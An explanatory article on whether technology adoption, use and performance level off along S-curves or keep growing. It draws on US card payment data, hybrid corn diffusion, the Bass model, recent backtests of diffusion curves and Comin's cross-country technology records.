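# Whether technology adoption and progress follow S-curves or grow without saturation

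## What is counted, and the shapes growth can take

An S-curve, or sigmoid, is a growth path that starts slowly, speeds up, and then slows towards a fixed ceiling. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted one to the spread of hybrid corn across American states, and economists have used the shape ever since to describe how new technologies reach their users. Forecasters often also assume this shape for how much people use a technology, how good it becomes, and lately the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI). No physical quantity can grow forever, because energy, materials and human attention are finite. The debate is about when growth slows, at what level, and in which measure.

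### One technology, three answers

The choice of measure matters even for payment cards. *The 2008 Survey of Consumer Payment Choice* (Foster, Meijer and colleagues, 2010) found that 93.4% of American consumers had a debit, credit or prepaid card in 2008. By 2024 the share had reached 99% (Foster, Greene and Stavins, 2025, *2024 Survey and Diary of Consumer Payment Choice*), so on this measure cards have almost no room left to grow.

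Card payments per person rose even when card ownership had almost no room left to grow. American consumers who kept payment diaries for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made 20 card payments a month in 2016 (12 debit and 8 credit) and 31 in 2025 (15 debit and 16 credit), according to a trade-press report, Digital Transactions' *Fed Payments Diary* (2026). The rise was far from steady. The monthly total was 20 in 2017, 19 in the pandemic year 2020 and 29 in 2023, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services (2026), and O'Brien and Phelps (2026), in *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice*, found no change in total card payments between 2024 and 2025.

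Large American debit card issuers spent an average of 5.0 cents to authorise, clear and settle a payment in 2011, excluding fraud, according to the Federal Reserve Board (2014). By 2017 the average was 3.6 cents, less than half the 2009 figure, as reported in Digital Transactions' *Debit Card Issuers' Authorization Costs Fell 54% in Eight Years*. By 2023 it had risen to 4.1 cents, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. So the cost stopped falling at some point after 2017, while the number of debit payments kept climbing, from 37.6 billion in 2009 to 100.7 billion in 2023.

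### Adoption, intensity, total use and performance

Adoption, which economists also call the extensive margin, is the share of possible users who have a technology. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) defines it as the number of adopters divided by a fixed number of potential adopters. This measure has a weakness, because it counts a company where one worker uses a new machine the same as a company where everyone does. Intensity of use, or the intensive margin, is how much each adopter uses the technology. Total use is adoption times intensity times the number of possible users, measured in units such as passenger-kilometres, kilowatt-hours or card payments per year. Technical performance is how well or how cheaply the technology does its job, whoever uses it, and the 4.1 cents above is one measure of it.

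Adoption figures depend on whether they count ownership or recent use. In the 2024 survey, 90% of consumers owned a debit card, but only 67% had paid with one in the previous 30 days. For credit cards, the figures were 82% and 72%. A forecaster who defines adoption as ownership will therefore see a higher plateau, and probably an earlier one, than one who defines it as recent use.

The online essay *S-Curves for Trend Forecasting* separates the spread of a technology from its improvement by what drives each. Word of mouth drives the spread, and barriers such as price or difficulty of use hold it back in each part of the market. Accumulated expertise drives improvement until the basic design reaches its limits. The essay concludes that one curve levelling off is no reason to expect the other to. It adds that the two influence each other, since a better product opens new markets and new users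 suggest further improvements. The essay describes the business research behind it as low quality, but the distinction between spread and improvement hardly depends on that research, and the card figures fit the distinction well enough.

### How total use can outgrow adoption

Total use is the product of three factors:

U = N × a × q

where N is the population, a the share of it that has adopted, and q the average use per adopter. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so

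growth of U = growth of N + growth of a + growth of q.

This is exact for continuously compounded rates and close enough for small annual percentages.

Suppose that half the people in an invented country of 100 million have a card and make 200 payments a year with it, for a total of 10 billion payments. If the population grows by 0.5% a year, the adopting share by 8% and payments per adopter by 3%, total use grows by about 11.5% a year and doubles every six years. Once the share reaches 98% and stops rising, total use grows by 3.5% a year and doubles every twenty years. That is much slower, but it is still exponential growth with no ceiling. If growth in payments per adopter rose to 11% a year at the same moment, growth in total use wouldn't slow at all.

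Real cards look much like the later phase. Adding up the card types in the Federal Reserve's *2024 Accessible Version of Trends in Noncash Payments* gives 65.5 billion American card payments in 2009. The Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Top-Line Data (CY 2015-24)* puts the 2024 figure at 187.7 billion, which works out at 7.3% growth a year. The rise in ownership from 93.4% to 99% can account for less than 0.4 points of that. (The totals include payments by businesses and governments, so the split is rough.)

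Consumers, however, made about as many payments of all kinds in 2025 (about 47 a month each) as in 2016 (45.9), after a dip in between. Over that period, cash fell from 14 payments a month to 6, while credit and debit cards rose from roughly 44% of all payments to 66%. Much of what looks like open-ended growth in intensity was thus growth in another share, cards' share of payments, which also can't exceed 100%. Once cards have replaced all the other payments they are going to replace, payments per cardholder can rise only if people pay for things more often. Whether use has its own ceiling depends on what q consists of, which has to be examined case by case.

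### The common growth curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per period. At a continuous rate g, it doubles every 0.69/g years, so at 7% a year it doubles about every ten years for as long as the rate holds.

The logistic curve is the commonest S-curve:

L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r sets the speed, and t₀ is the date when the curve reaches half its ceiling. The proportional growth rate is r(1 − L/K), so growth is nearly exponential at rate r when L is tiny compared with K, and the rate falls to zero as L approaches K. The amount added per year is rL(1 − L/K), which peaks at L = K/2. This is the inflection point, and the curve is symmetric about it.

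A technology's growth need not slow down as a mirror image of the way it sped up. The Gompertz curve has its inflection point at about 37% of the ceiling, which leaves a long approach to the top. The Richards curve adds a parameter, ν, to the logistic, so that the growth rate is (r/ν)(1 − (L/K)^ν). It is the logistic when ν = 1 and approaches the Gompertz as ν approaches zero. When ν = 4, the inflection point comes at 67% of the ceiling, after which growth stops rather abruptly. An analyst who assumes symmetry and sees annual additions peak will put the ceiling at twice the current level, but it would be 2.7 times that level under a Gompertz curve and 1.5 times under a Richards curve with ν = 4.

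Growth can also slow forever without approaching a ceiling. Under a power law, Q = a·t^b, the growth rate is b/t, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. With b = 2, doubling takes about four years from year 10 and about 41 years from year 100. Under logarithmic growth, Q = a + b·ln t, the quantity gains as much between years 10 and 100 as it did between years 1 and 10. People easily mistake such a curve for saturation, but it will pass any level given enough time.

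Comin and Mestieri propose another shape for measures that include intensity of use. In it, the logarithm of output is a straight-line trend with slope β₂, plus β₃ times the logarithm of the time since the technology arrived in a country. The growth rate is therefore β₂ + β₃/(time since arrival), which starts high and falls towards β₂. If β₂ is zero, output follows a power law. If β₂ is positive, growth slows for decades and then settles into a steady exponential.

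| Shape | Growth rate | On an ordinary scale | On a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | constant | ever steeper | straight line |
| Logistic | r(1 − L/K) | symmetric S | straight at first, then bending to flat |
| Gompertz | c·ln(K/L) | S with a long upper part | bending from the start, then flat |
| Power law | b/t | steeper if b > 1, flatter if b < 1 | bending, never flat |
| Logarithmic | b/(t·Q) | flatter from the start | bending more strongly, never quite flat |
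| Comin and Mestieri's form, with β₂ and β₃ positive | β₂ + β₃/(time since arrival) | steeper in the long run | bending, then a rising straight line |

### Reading a logarithmic plot

On a logarithmic scale, equal vertical distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. The slope of the line is the growth rate. A straight line means a constant rate, a line that bends upwards means a rising rate (growth faster than exponential), and a line that bends downwards means a falling rate.

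A logistic curve loses its S shape on a logarithmic scale, where it rises with a steadily decreasing slope. Its inflection point, conspicuous on an ordinary scale, is just one doubling below the ceiling. On a chart that covers a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, nine tenths of the height is below the inflection point, and most of that part of the curve looks like a straight line. This is one reason a ceiling is hard to estimate in advance.

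A downward bend is also weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks, because every shape in the table except the exponential bends downwards. Comin and Mestieri plot the logarithm of electricity output for the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Kenya, and all four lines bend downwards. This shows that growth rates fell, but it takes a long record to tell whether they were falling towards zero or towards some positive rate.

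### Level, additions and growth rate

On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls throughout, annual additions rise and then fall, and the level always rises. If a technology follows such a curve with a ceiling of 100 and r = 0.4, at a level of 10 it grows by 36% a year and adds 3.6 units. At 40 it grows by 24% and adds 9.6 units, and at 80 it grows by 8% and adds 6.4. Between 10 and 40, one analyst can truthfully report a slowdown because the growth rate has dropped by a third, while another can truthfully report an acceleration because annual additions have nearly tripled.

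American card payments show the same thing, though less neatly. The growth rates below come from the Federal Reserve, and the additions are differences between its rounded levels.

| Period | All cards: billions added | Growth per year | Debit: billions added | Growth per year | Credit: billions added | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–18 | 29.7 | 8.9% | 18.8 | 8.5% | 10.9 | 9.8% |
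| 2018–21 | 26.5 | 6.3% | 20.1 | 7.2% | 6.4 | 4.5% |
| 2021–24 | 30.0 | 6.0% | 13.9 | 4.1% | 16.1 | 9.6% |

For all cards together, the period with the slowest growth rate also had the largest increase in the number of payments. Debit cards on their own appear to have passed an inflection point, but one period of smaller additions is weak evidence of that. Credit cards also appeared to have passed one in 2021, after the pandemic had cut their use from 46.9 billion payments in 2019 to 42.2 billion in 2020. They then added 16.1 billion payments in three years, almost as much as the 17.3 billion they had added in the previous six.

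Cumulative totals need the most caution because they cannot fall, even when use of a technology does. Americans made 42.6 billion cheque payments in 2000 and 9.2 billion in 2024, but the cumulative total rose every year. What the series includes also matters, because whether "payments" saturated or kept growing depends on whether it counts one payment method or the successive methods used for the same purpose. Total noncash payments more than tripled over the same period, as cards and electronic transfers more than made up for the fall in cheques.

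### The positions

Observers broadly agree that adoption levels off, because a share cannot exceed 100% and the supply of new adopters runs out. Some think use levels off soon after adoption does, while others think it can keep growing for decades. There are two competing accounts of technical performance. In one, each design follows its own S-curve, and progress continues because new designs replace old ones (successive S-curves). In the other, performance improves at a fairly steady rate, with no visible steps. Some observers hold that AI capability is already levelling off, others that it is continuing on its established trend, and others that it is accelerating. Several of these positions can be true together because they concern different quantities. For example, nearly everyone could have an AI system within a few years while use per person and the capability of the systems both kept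 rising.

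## The case that adoption rises and levels off

People who forecast adoption with S-curves usually believe that very different technologies follow much the same path, that economists can identify what sets the ceiling (often well below 100%), and that a technology's early years help to predict the rest. These beliefs go further than the fact that an adoption share can't exceed 100%.

### Hybrid corn

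Seed companies make hybrid corn by crossing inbred parent lines. It yielded 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn, and American farmers began planting it on a large scale in the 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) studied the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed each year in 31 states and in 132 districts within them.

This percentage measures the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed, not the share of farmers who used it. Almost no farmer planted his whole crop with hybrid seed the first time he tried it, according to *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960). The acreage share therefore rose partly because more farmers tried the seed and partly because each of them planted more of it. Neither increase can continue once every farmer plants all of his corn with hybrids.

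Griliches fitted a logistic curve, P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt)), to each state's figures. He chose the ceiling K by eye, varying it until the points formed a straight line on logistic graph paper, as a logistic curve does when the ceiling is right. He then estimated a and b by least squares, leaving out years when the share was below 5% or above 95% of the ceiling. This reduced each state's history to three numbers: an origin (the date when hybrid seed reached 10% of its ceiling), a slope (b) and a ceiling (K). The last column below is calculated from the slope.

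| State | Origin | Slope | Ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Wisconsin | 1936 | 0.69 | 91% | 6.4 |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 94% | 9.8 |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 78% | 8.0 |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 53% | 9.8 |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% | 8.8 |

The curve explained at least 89% of the variance in every state, and at least 97% in most. Griliches advised caution about these figures because he had dropped the extreme years and measured the fit after transforming the data to turn the curve into a straight line. Choosing the ceiling that makes the transformed data straightest also makes the fit look better than it is.

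Griliches explained the three numbers by profit. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and seed companies went first to places where they expected to earn most, which meant places with a lot of corn. When he grouped districts by the year they reached 10%, the rank correlation between that year and the density of corn land was 0.7, or 0.9 without the Southeast. His explanation of the origin was the weaker part of his case, because when he put several explanations into one regression on the state data, he never got more than one significant coefficient.

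The slope was steeper where farmers stood to gain more. Hybrids raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so they added the most bushels per acre where yields were already high. A large gain is also easier to notice in a trial planting, so farmers there took less time to convince themselves. Farms with more acres of corn gained more in total, and areas where such farms were common also switched faster.

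Profit also explained the ceilings. In most of the Corn Belt the average gain was so large that no farmer lost by switching, and by 1959 hybrids covered close to 100% of the acreage. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where yields were low and erratic, hybrids were profitable only on better or irrigated land, and their share levelled off at about 30 to 60%.

Griliches wrote that these ceilings would move with better hybrids or a better market for corn. In 1957 he put the ceiling at 53% in Louisiana and 60% in Mississippi and South Carolina, but three years later he expected the South to settle at 70 to 80%.

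He also reported that the economist Edwin Mansfield had found much the same pattern in industry, for innovations such as diesel locomotives and continuous mining machines. The logistic curve summarised Mansfield's data well. The innovations' profitability relative to the alternatives and the size of the initial investment they required explained most of the differences in how fast they spread.

### Why adoption might follow an S-curve

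According to Geroski's survey of the field, *Models of Technology Diffusion*, the most common explanation is that adoption spreads like an epidemic and is held back by lack of information. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, each adopter talks to one random person a month, and one in ten of the non-adopters reached this way adopts. The number of adopters then follows a logistic curve. With 10 adopters, nearly every conversation is with a non-adopter, but there are only 10 conversations, so the town gains about one adopter a month. With 500 adopters, half of the conversations are with non-adopters, and the town gains 25. With 990, almost every conversation is with someone who already has the technology, and the gain is back to about one a month.

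The main alternative, which economists call the probit account, works even if everyone knows about the technology from the first day. Potential adopters differ in how much they would gain, and each one adopts when the gain exceeds the cost. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) notes that this produces an S-curve if incomes follow a bell curve and the price falls steadily. Suppose the most each person would pay for a device follows a bell curve with an average of $500 and a standard deviation of $150, and the price starts at $800 and drops by $150 every three years. The share of people who find it worth buying goes from 2% to 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. The price cuts are equal, but the middle two each add more than twice as many buyers as the first or last because most people's limits are near the average.

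The sociologist Everett Rogers made this kind of bell curve famous. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) lists his 1962 theory alongside the work of Griliches and Mansfield. Rogers assumed that adoption dates follow a bell curve and divided adopters into innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (13.5%), an early and a late majority (34% each) and laggards (16%). These groups are defined by when people adopt, and don't by themselves explain why some adopt earlier than others.

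The two accounts imply different ceilings. If only information holds people back, everyone who could use the technology eventually gets it. In the probit account, adoption stops rising when the price stops falling. If the device's price settles at $350, adoption levels off at 84%, and a later price cut or a better product would start it rising again. Hybrid corn fits the probit account better, though Griliches also thought that farmers needed time to learn. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) points out that both accounts explain the slowdown by market saturation, but earlier studies mostly treated the product as if it didn't improve while it spread.

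### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass combined two reasons for buying a new product. Some people buy it on their own initiative or because of advertising, and others because they see that people around them have it. If M is the number of eventual adopters and N the number so far, then

new adopters per year = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N).

The first bracket is the chance that someone who hasn't adopted does so this year. It has a constant part, p, and a part that grows with the share of adopters, q × N/M. The second bracket is the number of people left. Here is a run for an invented market of 1,000 households, with p = 0.02 and q = 0.4:

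| Year | Adopters at start | Chance that a remaining household adopts | New adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0% | 20 |
| 3 | 47 | 3.9% | 37 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.4% | 64 |
| 7 | 277 | 13.1% | 95 |
| 9 | 478 | 21.1% | 110 |
| 11 | 693 | 29.7% | 91 |
| 13 | 856 | 36.2% | 52 |
| 15 | 943 | 39.7% | 22 |

Households that have not yet adopted become steadily more likely to do so throughout the period. Sales to new adopters fall after year 9 only because few such households are left.

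If p is zero, the formula reduces to the logistic curve, but someone has to adopt first to get it started. If q is smaller than p, new adoptions are highest at the beginning, so total adoption rises more and more slowly and doesn't form an S. The slow start therefore depends on imitation. Adoption levels off because the model assumes a fixed number of eventual adopters, which the forecaster has to supply. The model counts only first purchases, not replacements or how much people use the product.

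### One curve for 120 technologies

These mechanisms make an S-curve plausible, but they don't show how closely real technologies follow one. The most ambitious recent test is in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, an Oxford working paper by Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026). Wagenvoort's doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), describes the test's design in detail.

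The team collected 1,362 time series, on subjects from medieval monasteries to mobile phones, and kept 120 of them, one per technology. Each series needed at least ten observations, including five from before the technology reached 35% of its estimated ceiling. It also had to have passed 80% of that ceiling, which may build levelling off into the result. An automatic test flagged 306 possible declines in the original collection, and the team then cut off any decline that followed a peak, such as that of steamships or telegrams. For these technologies, the "ceiling" was the peak they reached before something better replaced them.

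Only 42 of the 120 series are shares, such as the vaccinated share of a population. The other 78 are absolute amounts, such as kilometres of railway track. Neither group exactly measures adoption or total use. Some of the shares are an energy source's share of all useful energy, which measures its market share and not its number of users. Wagenvoort treats the absolute amounts as stocks, meaning how much equipment exists, regardless of how heavily people use it. Where a source gave annual production or sales, he added the figures into a cumulative total, though he says few of the final series are of this kind.

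This mixture makes the results harder to read as a finding about adoption, but in one respect it helps the case. Nothing in arithmetic stops a country from laying ever more track, yet Wagenvoort found no significant difference between shares and absolute amounts in how fast they grew or how well the curve fitted them. (With groups this small, the tests could have missed a modest difference.)

The team prefers the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, which is the Richards curve in slightly different notation, with β in place of ν. They settled on β = 2/3 for all technologies, which puts the inflection point at about 46% of the ceiling, between those of the Gompertz and logistic curves. Growth starts out nearly exponential, as on a logistic curve, but approaches the ceiling more slowly. Going from half the ceiling to 99% of it takes about a quarter longer than going from 1% to half.

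After the team rescaled every series to the same ceiling, speed and date, this one curve explained 93% of the variance. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the rescaling uses values fitted to each technology's whole history, and many paths that rise and flatten would look alike after rescaling. The preferred curve has also changed. In an undated talk abstract at the Santa Fe Institute, J. Doyne Farmer, one of the team, described what appears to be an earlier version of the work, with 47 technologies and a Gompertz curve. One reason for the change, given in the thesis, is that averaging technologies that grow at different speeds and times can produce a Gompertz-like path even if none of them follows one.

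### Forecasting the later part from the earlier part

Backtests are a better guide than curves fitted in hindsight. Wagenvoort and his co-authors hid the later part of each series and forecast it from the earlier part, with cutoffs at 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the technology's eventual ceiling. Only 68 of the 120 series had enough early observations to be tested from 5%, but all 120 could be tested from 50%. The team began with the same assumptions about every technology, updated them with the visible data, drew 10,000 possible futures, and used the median as the forecast.

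Forecasts made from 5% had a median error within a factor of two, even decades ahead and, for the slowest technologies, up to a century ahead. If the forecast was 100, the outcome was usually between 50 and 200, though a sizeable minority of forecasts missed by more. Forecasts from later starting points had substantially smaller errors.

Being right to within a factor of two is a good result for a technology that still has a twentyfold increase ahead of it. However, the result came only partly from the visible data. The starting assumption about the ceiling peaked at 36 times the current level, and Wagenvoort acknowledges that this assumption outweighs the data early in a technology's life. A real forecaster also wouldn't know that the technology was at 5% of its ceiling, which the team could work out only afterwards.

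The main rivals were the logistic and Gompertz curves, the two that forecasters use most, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024). From the 5% starting point, the Bertalanffy-Richards curve had a lower median error than the logistic at every horizon, but its uncertainty ranges were only marginally better. The Gompertz curve did slightly better over short horizons and much worse over long ones, with forecasts that were systematically too low and far too confident. The Bass model also performed poorly. The logistic curve therefore remains a reasonable choice, but the Gompertz curve is riskier for long-range forecasts.

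None of the curves fully described the data. In forecasts from the 5% start, errors beyond about 15% of the ceiling were larger than they would have been if technologies followed the Bertalanffy-Richards curve with random noise, so the team widened its forecast ranges. The team had also chosen β = 2/3 using all 120 complete histories, so the tests weren't entirely out of sample, although a less strictly filtered set of 154 technologies gave similar results.

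### Solar power in 2050

Wagenvoort and colleagues applied the method to solar power, which is far from mature. Their median forecast is that solar panels will supply about 85 petawatt-hours (PWh, or trillion kilowatt-hours) in 2050, about as much as all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90% interval runs from 18 to 290 PWh. The forecast is for total use, measured by energy produced, rather than the share of people or countries with solar panels.

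The top of that interval is 16 times the bottom. Solar supplied 1.9 PWh in 2024. Reaching 18 PWh would take average growth of about 9% a year, reaching 85 PWh would take 16%, and reaching 290 PWh would take 21%. Even 21% is well below the recent rate of roughly 30%, so the whole interval implies that growth will slow, but not when. At 16% a year, solar would need 19 years to go from the bottom of the interval to the top. At the bottom, solar would supply a bit more than half as much electricity as the world generated from all sources in 2024 (31 PWh). At the top, it would supply more than three times all the useful energy consumed today, which would require an enormous increase in demand that the model doesn't explain.

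The interval is this wide because solar growth still looks almost exponential, so the data contain very little information about the ceiling. Standard curve fits tend to put the ceiling too low at this stage. An earlier version of the forecast, in the thesis, puts solar between 0.3% and 14% of the way to its ceiling. Its 2050 interval was even wider, 13 to 470 PWh, which suggests that the tails depend a good deal on modelling choices. For wind, whose growth seems to have begun slowing, both versions give an interval of 4 to 17 PWh, a factor of about four.

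The lower bound of the solar forecast's interval is more than twice 7.7 PWh, the typical 2050 figure in the scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's latest full assessment. The forecast is therefore a serious reason to think those scenarios are too low, but it is a poor basis for deciding how large an electricity grid to build.

### What makes some technologies spread faster

Technologies that follow an S-curve can still spread at very different speeds. In *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) examined these speeds using an expanded version of the Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) dataset, which has 5,990 national time series on 130 technologies in 228 countries. They fitted a logistic curve to each series and used its steepness as the measure of speed. Only 1,750 series passed their checks on fit quality,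 so the study can compare the speeds of technologies that followed an S-curve but can't show how many did.

In the median case, a technology took 27.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in a country. Newer technologies spread much faster, with the typical time falling from 44 years for the oldest technology in the data, commercialised in 1743, to 7.2 years for the newest, from 2011. Part of this difference could be due to selection, because a recent technology can have completed most of an S-curve by now only if it spread quickly. Greene and colleagues still found that newer technologies spread faster after controlling for the number of observations in each series, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

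They also found faster adoption for technologies that were cheap per unit, short-lived, simple and standardised, and that needed little material for their value. Individuals adopted faster than firms, but firms were faster when unit cost was held constant, so individuals seem to have been faster mainly because they buy cheaper things. A country's characteristics mattered less than the technology's. State capacity, for example, explained only 2% of the variation in adoption speed on its own.

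No combination of characteristics tested explained more than 32% of the variation. None of the variables measures how much an adopter gains by switching, which was the core of Griliches's explanation for hybrid corn.

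## The case that use keeps growing after adoption ends

The main evidence that total use doesn't follow an S-curve comes from the economists Comin, Hobijn and Rovito. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (2006), they tried to fit logistic curves to thousands of national records, covering about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over the last 200 years. They concluded that S-curves, and the logistic in particular, describe the spread of technologies poorly when the data measure how heavily people use them. They repeated the test with slightly different counts in *A new approach to measuring technology* (2008). If they are right, the S-curve is the wrong default for electricity demand, air travel and anything else that forecasters measure by volume.

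### What the records measure

Their dataset is called CHAT, for Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) describes three kinds of series: numbers of machines, such as the tonnage of sailing ships; amounts of work done with a technology, such as tonnes of steel from blast-oxygen furnaces; and numbers of users, such as households with cable television. For most technologies, Comin and Hobijn divided the figure by population to get a measure that combines adoption with intensity of use.

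CHAT covers so many countries because national totals are much easier to find than surveys of individual firms or households. But a total can't show when adoption ended in a country, or how much each adopter used the technology afterwards. CHAT can therefore show that total use kept growing, but not that it grew because existing users used the technology more.

The coverage is also uneven. Forty-nine of the technologies in the 2006 version are medical, and the data on most of these cover only rich countries. Many of the medical series start around 1990, as do the figures on card payments and cash machines. That leaves about fifteen years of data, which is a short time in which to see a whole S-curve.

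### The test

Comin and colleagues fitted a separate logistic curve to each technology in each country, such as cars in Tanzania. Among the curves they could estimate, 92% explained more than 90% of the variance. They gave this little weight, because a rising curve will fit almost any rising series well. Instead, they judged each curve by whether it rose, whether it reached 1% of its ceiling at a believable date, and whether the technology had a fixed ceiling at all.

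| | 2006 paper | 2008 article |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5,700 | 5,678 |
| Too little curvature to fit a logistic | 1,319 (counted as failures) | 1,291 (set aside) |
| Negative speed, attributed to obsolescence | 467 (not counted as failures) | 466 (set aside) |
| Negative speed for other reasons | 462 | 454 |
| Arrival before the technology's invention | 224 | 202 |
| Implausibly late arrival | 331 | 336 |
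| Rising ceiling | 1,171 | 1,098 |
| Reported failures | 3,507 of 5,700 (62%) | 2,084 of 3,921 (53%) |

The 2008 counts come from Comin and Mestieri. In 1,291 pairs, the data had too little curvature to pin down a logistic. In another 466, the fitted speed was negative, meaning that use was falling, which the economists attributed to obsolescence. They judged that something better had probably replaced a technology if its fitted speed was negative in at least half of the countries that had it. Fifteen technologies met this criterion, including open-hearth steel, sailing ships and cheques. That left 3,921 pairs to test.

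In 454 of these, the speed was negative even though the technology wasn't obsolete by this rule. In Tanzania, for example, the number of cars grew more slowly than the population, so cars per person fell. In 202 pairs, the fitted curve reached 1% of its ceiling before anyone had invented the technology. This tends to happen when a series rises steeply from the start and then flattens, as television ownership did in Sweden. A logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint, so fitting one to such a series adds a long, slow start that never took place.

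In 336 pairs, the curve reached 1% too late, which the economists defined as at least 150 years after the invention or 20 years after the country's first recorded figure. One of these was car ownership in Taiwan, which was nearly flat at first and picked up towards the end of the data. In the remaining 1,098 failures, the technology had a rising ceiling. Comin and Mestieri give the total number of failures as 2,084, or 53% of the testable pairs. The four counts add up to 2,090, but the difference is negligible.

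The failure rate depends much more on how the 1,291 pairs with too little curvature are counted. In 2006, Comin and colleagues counted such pairs as failures, which is the main reason their failure rate was higher that year. Comin and Mestieri later attributed the lack of curvature to data that covered only the late stages of diffusion. If so, many of these technologies may already have levelled off. The 2008 rate rises to 65% if all of these pairs are counted as failures and falls to 40% if they are all counted as successes.

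### Ceilings judged by eye

Rising ceilings account for more than half of the 2008 failures. The 2006 paper describes how Comin and colleagues identified them without any estimation. They looked at charts of air travel, electricity, telephones, card payments and mobile phones, and saw no fixed ceiling. They then added fourteen technologies that they thought clearly fitted the same profile, including cars, trucks, televisions, personal computers, rail travel and cash machines. Every pairing of a country with one of these nineteen technologies counted as a failure if it had passed the earlier checks, regardless of that country's own record. They described the list as conservative and the ceilings as variable "a priori".

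This judgement isn't unreasonable, since passenger-kilometres per person have no arithmetic limit. But it assumes much of what the test was meant to establish. A proper test would have compared a fixed-ceiling curve with a rising-ceiling curve in each country. Without the rising ceilings, the failure rate drops to 25%.

The list also includes cheques, which the same paper counts among the technologies recently replaced by something better. In the United States, cheque payments have fallen steeply while card payments, also on the list, have kept growing, so the economists' judgement has held up there for only one of the two.

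Counting pairs also gives extra weight to technologies that many countries report, so most pairs can fail even if most technologies don't. Electricity production, with data for 149 countries, can contribute about six times as many failures as heart transplants, with data for 25. The nineteen technologies with supposedly rising ceilings are only about a sixth of the technologies in the dataset.

### Failing the test and growing without limit

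A series can depart from a logistic curve without growing forever. Cars per person in Tanzania were falling. Television ownership in Sweden was slowing down, as one would expect near a ceiling, but less symmetrically than a logistic curve allows. Car ownership in Taiwan had only just begun to accelerate, so the data can't show what happened later. Only the rising-ceiling category bears directly on whether growth stops, and the economists used their judgement to decide which series belonged in it.

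There is also little reason to think that the other 47% of testable pairs followed an S-curve. A pair passed if its fitted curve rose and started at a believable date, and its technology wasn't on the list of nineteen. Many paths that aren't S-curves would meet those conditions.

About two dozen of the technologies in the 2006 version are shares, such as the percentage of children vaccinated against measles. If intensity of use explains why series depart from the S-curve, these should depart from it much less often than the rest. Comin and colleagues give only the combined counts, so the test doesn't isolate the effect they attribute to intensity. It does show that a logistic is a risky default for national records of this kind, many of which are short and some of which are falling.

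### A curve without a ceiling

Comin and Mestieri's alternative curve adds a logarithm to a steady trend, so use grows at a rate of β₂ + β₃/(years since arrival). With β₂ = 0.02 and β₃ = 1, use grows by 12% a year in year 10, 4% in year 50 and 3% in year 100. The rate approaches 2% but never reaches it, so use never stops growing. Use multiplies by 11 between years 10 and 50, and by another 5.4 between years 50 and 100.

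A forecaster could easily mistake the first fifty years for the approach to a ceiling. If use followed a logistic curve and its growth rate fell from 12% to 4% over the same forty years, it would by then have reached two thirds of its ceiling and could grow by only about another 50%.

The alternative curve can also describe a decline. If β₂ is −0.02 instead, use peaks in year 50 and then falls. But no values make the curve level off at a fixed ceiling. A good fit is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling unless a curve with a ceiling fits the same data worse.

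For 25 technologies, Comin and Mestieri fitted a version that also includes national income. They kept the 67% of technology-country pairs whose estimated arrival date was plausible and reasonably precise. Most of the implausible estimates came from records that missed the early years. In the pairs they kept, the curve explained an average of 79% of the variance that remained after they removed a steady trend. This measure is more demanding than the one that gave the logistic over 90%, so the two figures can't be compared.

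### Why use might keep growing

In the economic argument for this curve, a technology is a succession of improved versions, called vintages. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) treats the first tractor as a new technology and each later model as a new vintage. Countries adopt vintages after a delay, which averaged 47 years across the 15 technologies in the study.

New vintages of a technology raise productivity in two ways. Each vintage is better than the last by a constant percentage, which gives steady growth (the embodiment effect). Producers also gain from having more vintages to combine (the variety effect), but this gain shrinks as the number of vintages grows. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) shows that only the variety effect makes the productivity path bend on a logarithmic scale, since everything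 else in it grows at a steady rate. Growth is therefore fast in the early decades and then slows to a steady rate.

Comin and Hobijn's model predicts an S-curve for the share of producers who have adopted a technology, but not for the amount they produce with it. Adoption can therefore level off while better versions of the technology keep increasing output.

Higher productivity makes whatever the technology produces cheaper, and buyers then want more of it. In Comin and Mestieri's 2013 version of the model, the demand for output produced with a technology is

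Y_τ = Y × p^(−ε)

where Y is national income, p is the price of that output and ε measures how strongly buyers respond to the price. They use a parameter value that implies an ε of about 4.6, so a price cut of 1% raises demand by about 4.6%.

Rising income has two opposing effects on demand for a technology. When income rises by 1%, people buy 1% more at a given price. But wages rise by 1% too, and since labour accounts for 70% of costs in the model, the price goes up by 0.7%, which reduces demand by 3.2%. If the technology doesn't improve, its use falls by a net 2.2% or so. With income per person growing at 2% a year and a constant population, the technology's productivity has to grow by about 1% a year to keep its use from shrinking.

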